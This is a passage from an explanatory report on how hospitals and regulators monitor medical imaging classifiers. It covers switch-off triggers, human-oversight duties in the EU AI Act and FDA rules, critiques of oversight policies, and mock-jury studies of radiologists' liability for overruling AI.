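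Incident reports have a similar weakness. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm and 4% described a near miss. These percentages don't measure the risk to patients, because nobody knows how many times the devices ran or how many incidents went unreported.

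A hospital can still learn a great deal from a single report if it is detailed enough. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviews modelled on the meetings at which surgeons reconstruct a bad outcome without assigning blame. Such a review needs the input, the output, what the user saw, the system's logs and the model version, but ordinary safety reports often leave these out. The version matters because 44.9% of the radiology AI devices in a study cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin had received software updates. Hospitals also have to keep the data long enough to review it. Luis and colleagues could not analyse the images and outputs from one of their two trusts because the platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days.

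### When to switch the classifier off

Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend agreeing on limits before deployment, with a named person responsible for each and a range of responses: restricting use, changing the threshold, returning to an earlier version, suspending the system or withdrawing it. They describe their scheme as a set of safeguards to test, not a proven standard. For the head CT classifier at the small hospital, the limits might look like this:

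| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| No result within 15 minutes | Treat the scan as unanalysed and put it in the urgent queue |
| New scanner or software version | Keep the output from readers until a local test is complete |
| Flag rate crosses its CUSUM limit | Audit 50 recent scans blind within a week |
| 12 or more misses among 70 bleeds | Suspend use and look for the cause |
| Serious harm after a missed bleed | Save all records and suspend use if other patients could be at risk |

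A classifier can be worth running even with a higher miss rate. If radiologists read every scan promptly and do not rely on the output, a classifier that misses 20% of bleeds may still alert them to the other 80% sooner. The hospital should compare how quickly and how often its staff find bleeds with and without the classifier.

Switching off a classifier is also harder if the hospital depends on it. In the MASAI trial, sorting by risk score cut the number of readings by 44%. If a screening programme had reduced its staff to match, it would need almost 80% more readings as soon as it returned to double reading, so it has to arrange for extra readers in advance.

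## Regulation and liability

Hospitals that run blind audits of their classifiers, or agree in advance when to switch them off, mostly do so voluntarily. Regulators require manufacturers to state how accurate their products are, and usually expect a person to catch the remaining errors. When that person misses one, courts and insurers decide who pays.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, medical devices with AI are high-risk unless their makers may certify them without an outside assessor. Remote biometric identification, which includes police searches for a face from CCTV, is also high-risk. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider, and the hospital or police force that uses it is the deployer.

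*Article 15*, as reproduced online by the European Commission, requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The provider must declare the level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. In the Swiss mammography study, for example, sensitivity was 83.8% overall but 65.7% on Philips machines. A provider that knew of this gap would have to disclose it, but one that had never compared the machines would have no figure to give.

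Article 14 covers the people who supervise the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
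- stop the system safely

Knowing about automation bias protects people only weakly against it. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who knew that the AI made errors still copied many of them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes beyond awareness with a general rule that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. But it does not define "effectively" or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

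Under the article, deployers of remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

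The European Commission's *Article 26* bars police who search recorded images from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. The word "solely" makes this rule easy to satisfy. A photo line-up like the one before Jalil Richardson's arrest might be enough, although such a line-up adds little independent evidence.

Article 26 also imposes duties on the deploying institution itself. A hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. How soon a hospital has such a reason depends on how well it monitors. The small hospital in the earlier example needed about 17 months to confirm that its classifier's miss rate had doubled.

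None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which gives late technical standards as one reason. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include police face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also weakens a general duty on training. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

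The rules for medical devices could still change. Manufacturers wanted device law alone to govern their products, but the Omnibus negotiators kept medical devices under the high-risk requirements, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026) by the manufacturers' trade association, MedTech Europe. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would lift those requirements from medical devices but let the Commission reintroduce some of them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee, whose position is not yet law, also wants medical institutions to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices.

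### The FDA's approach

The FDA regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. It sets no general minimum accuracy, and the evidence it expects depends on the product's role. When it authorised the retinal system IDx-DR, it created a category whose rules require clinical tests of sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. For software that marks suspicious regions on an image, it recommends studies that compare readers' accuracy with and without the marks. Software that only reorders a radiologist's queue usually reaches the market on evidence of its own accuracy and speed. A hospital may therefore buy queue software that detects bleeds even though nobody has tested whether radiologists still find the bleeds it misses.

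The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers report confidence intervals and results for subgroups, plan how they will monitor performance after sale, and consider how well people perform with the device. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

Manufacturers normally need a new authorisation before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a learned classifier, which its maker may want to retrain every few months, this would be slow. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA can approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance on these plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

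1. a description of each planned change
2. a protocol for making and testing the change, with the results it must achieve
3. an assessment of the change's benefits and risks

A plan for a mammography classifier might let the manufacturer set a new threshold for one make of machine without returning to the FDA, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test images stays above a stated value. The hospital would still need to run a local test.

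A 2016 law exempts decision-support software for health professionals from device regulation if it does not analyse images or signals, works with medical information, supports the professional's decision, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A classifier that reads mammograms is not exempt, even if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations, because it analyses images. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this position, saying it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

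The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can review the reasons for a recommendation will not rely mainly on the software. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, physicians resisted wrong suggestions better than lay people did, which gives that assumption mixed support.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require meaningful human input. All depend on people noticing when the algorithm is wrong, and Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people generally cannot do this reliably.

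If he is right, an oversight rule gives little protection and also removes an obstacle to using a flawed system. An agency that could not otherwise defend an algorithm's error rate can point to the official who makes the final decision. Something similar may have happened with the British custody-image search, where officials knew the software was biased and the safeguards relied on staff to check each match.

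*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people come to trust them. It also says that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems, but this is too strong because Article 14 names automation bias. Weaker supervision does not always mean more harm. If a classifier misses 10% of bleeds and radiologists catch 60% of those, 4% of all bleeds go undetected. If a better classifier misses 2% and radiologists, trusting it more, catch only 20% of those, 1.6% go undetected.

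Green proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that its staff can perform the oversight it assigns them. It would then submit this justification to public review.

For many classifiers, it is practical to require evidence that human reviewers catch the classifier's errors. Suppose a regulator wants proof that radiologists catch more than half of the bleeds that a detector misses. If they actually catch 70%, a test with a 5% risk of wrongly passing them and an 80% chance of correctly passing them would need about 37 missed bleeds, by the formula used earlier for monitoring. A hospital with 50 bleeds a year and a detector that misses 10% of them would need more than seven years to collect these cases. A manufacturer could collect them from many hospitals and mix them with ordinary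 scans. This suggests that the manufacturer should run the test and each hospital should check that its own staffing and reading times match the test conditions. The test may still overstate how many missed bleeds radiologists catch, because they might be more alert during a test than on a night shift.

Article 26 is already partly in line with Green's position, because it makes the deployer responsible for its overseers' training, authority and support. A hospital that gave a radiologist too little time to check the output might therefore be at fault itself. But the article only requires overseers to be competent and doesn't require proof that they catch errors. The FDA's reader studies come closer to such proof, although they usually compare readers with and without the software, which corresponds to only one of the two standards for successful oversight that Schlicker and colleagues propose.

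Green's conclusion about government algorithms does not apply equally to every medical use. Specialists can correct a retinal system's false alarms, and radiologists in the MASAI trial worked well with AI. His objection applies best where overseers have only the evidence the machine has already used, or too little time to examine it properly.

### Liability for overruling the machine

The law has usually held clinicians responsible for a diagnosis even when software contributed to it. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of the position in the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a harmful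 AI outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Few court decisions show how juries treat a radiologist who disagreed with an AI system. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) explains that most malpractice cases settle out of court and the rest take years, so researchers use invented cases. In a 2025 study, more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

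The mock jurors judged the radiologist less severely when they were told the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This is reasonable, because a flag is weak evidence of negligence if many flags are wrong. At the British teleradiology company described earlier, about 42% of the bleeding detector's flags were false alarms (69 of roughly 165). A hospital that has measured its classifier's positive predictive value can therefore use that figure to defend a radiologist who reasonably dismissed a flag.

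A second study, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, tested whether the order of reading affects blame. The researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury (AJMC, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants given the single-reading version found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the two-reading version, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

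If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference of 22 percentage points is roughly 11 to 33, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reason for the difference is unclear. Participants may simply have given the radiologist credit for reading the scan twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, but this fits poorly because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. To separate the two explanations, a study would need a third version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result.

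The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the mock trial, and the patient suffered the same injury. A reading procedure can therefore reduce a doctor's liability without making the patient safer. Bernstein and colleagues expect two readings to reduce anchoring and automation bias but take more time. The mock trial did not measure accuracy, and experiments in which people made a judgment before seeing the AI's result were mixed. A recorded first reading could also count against a radiologist who suspected a bleed but changed their mind because the AI called the scan normal.

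Fear of contradicting the machine could make over-reliance worse. Suppose a missed bleed does 40 times as much harm to the patient as an unnecessary follow-up scan. By the threshold formula given earlier, a follow-up is worthwhile when the probability of a bleed is above 1/41, or 2.4%. If the radiologist also counts the legal liability for missing a bleed that the AI flagged, and gives it 20 times the weight of an unnecessary scan, the threshold falls to 1/61, or 1.6%. Flagged patients with a risk between those two values then get scans that protect the radiologist but aren't worthwhile for the patient. This fear gives the radiologist no extra reason to search for bleeds that the classifier missed, because unflagged scans have no AI finding to contradict.

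The jury studies show that radiologists have a motive to defer to AI, but not how often that motive changes a diagnosis. Evidence from radiologists themselves is limited. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel legally compelled to follow up a mark they doubted, and the chest X-ray experiment on keeping AI results in the record had too few readings to be conclusive.

### The moral crumple zone

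*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they only partly controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it.

A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the collision but did not classify her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to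 endangerment in 2023.

The manufacturer of a radiology classifier chooses the training data, the hospital chooses the threshold and the caseload, and the radiologist signs the report. If the classifier doesn't flag a cancer and a radiologist with only seconds to look at each image misses it, a negligence claim will start with the radiologist who signed. Formal oversight duties may add to this legal risk. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that how closely someone followed the oversight instructions will matter if the system causes harm. A radiologist would find it hard to prove they had followed an instruction to "remain aware" of automation bias.

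The person nearest to the failure sometimes deserves blame, depending on whether they had the time, information and authority to catch the error. Police could have checked Angela Lipps's bank records before they arrested her, and the software did not prevent them from doing so.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient can therefore claim against the software's manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was defective. If the manufacturer of a classifier that detects bleeds has declared a miss rate of 10%, a single missed bleed is weak proof of a defect.
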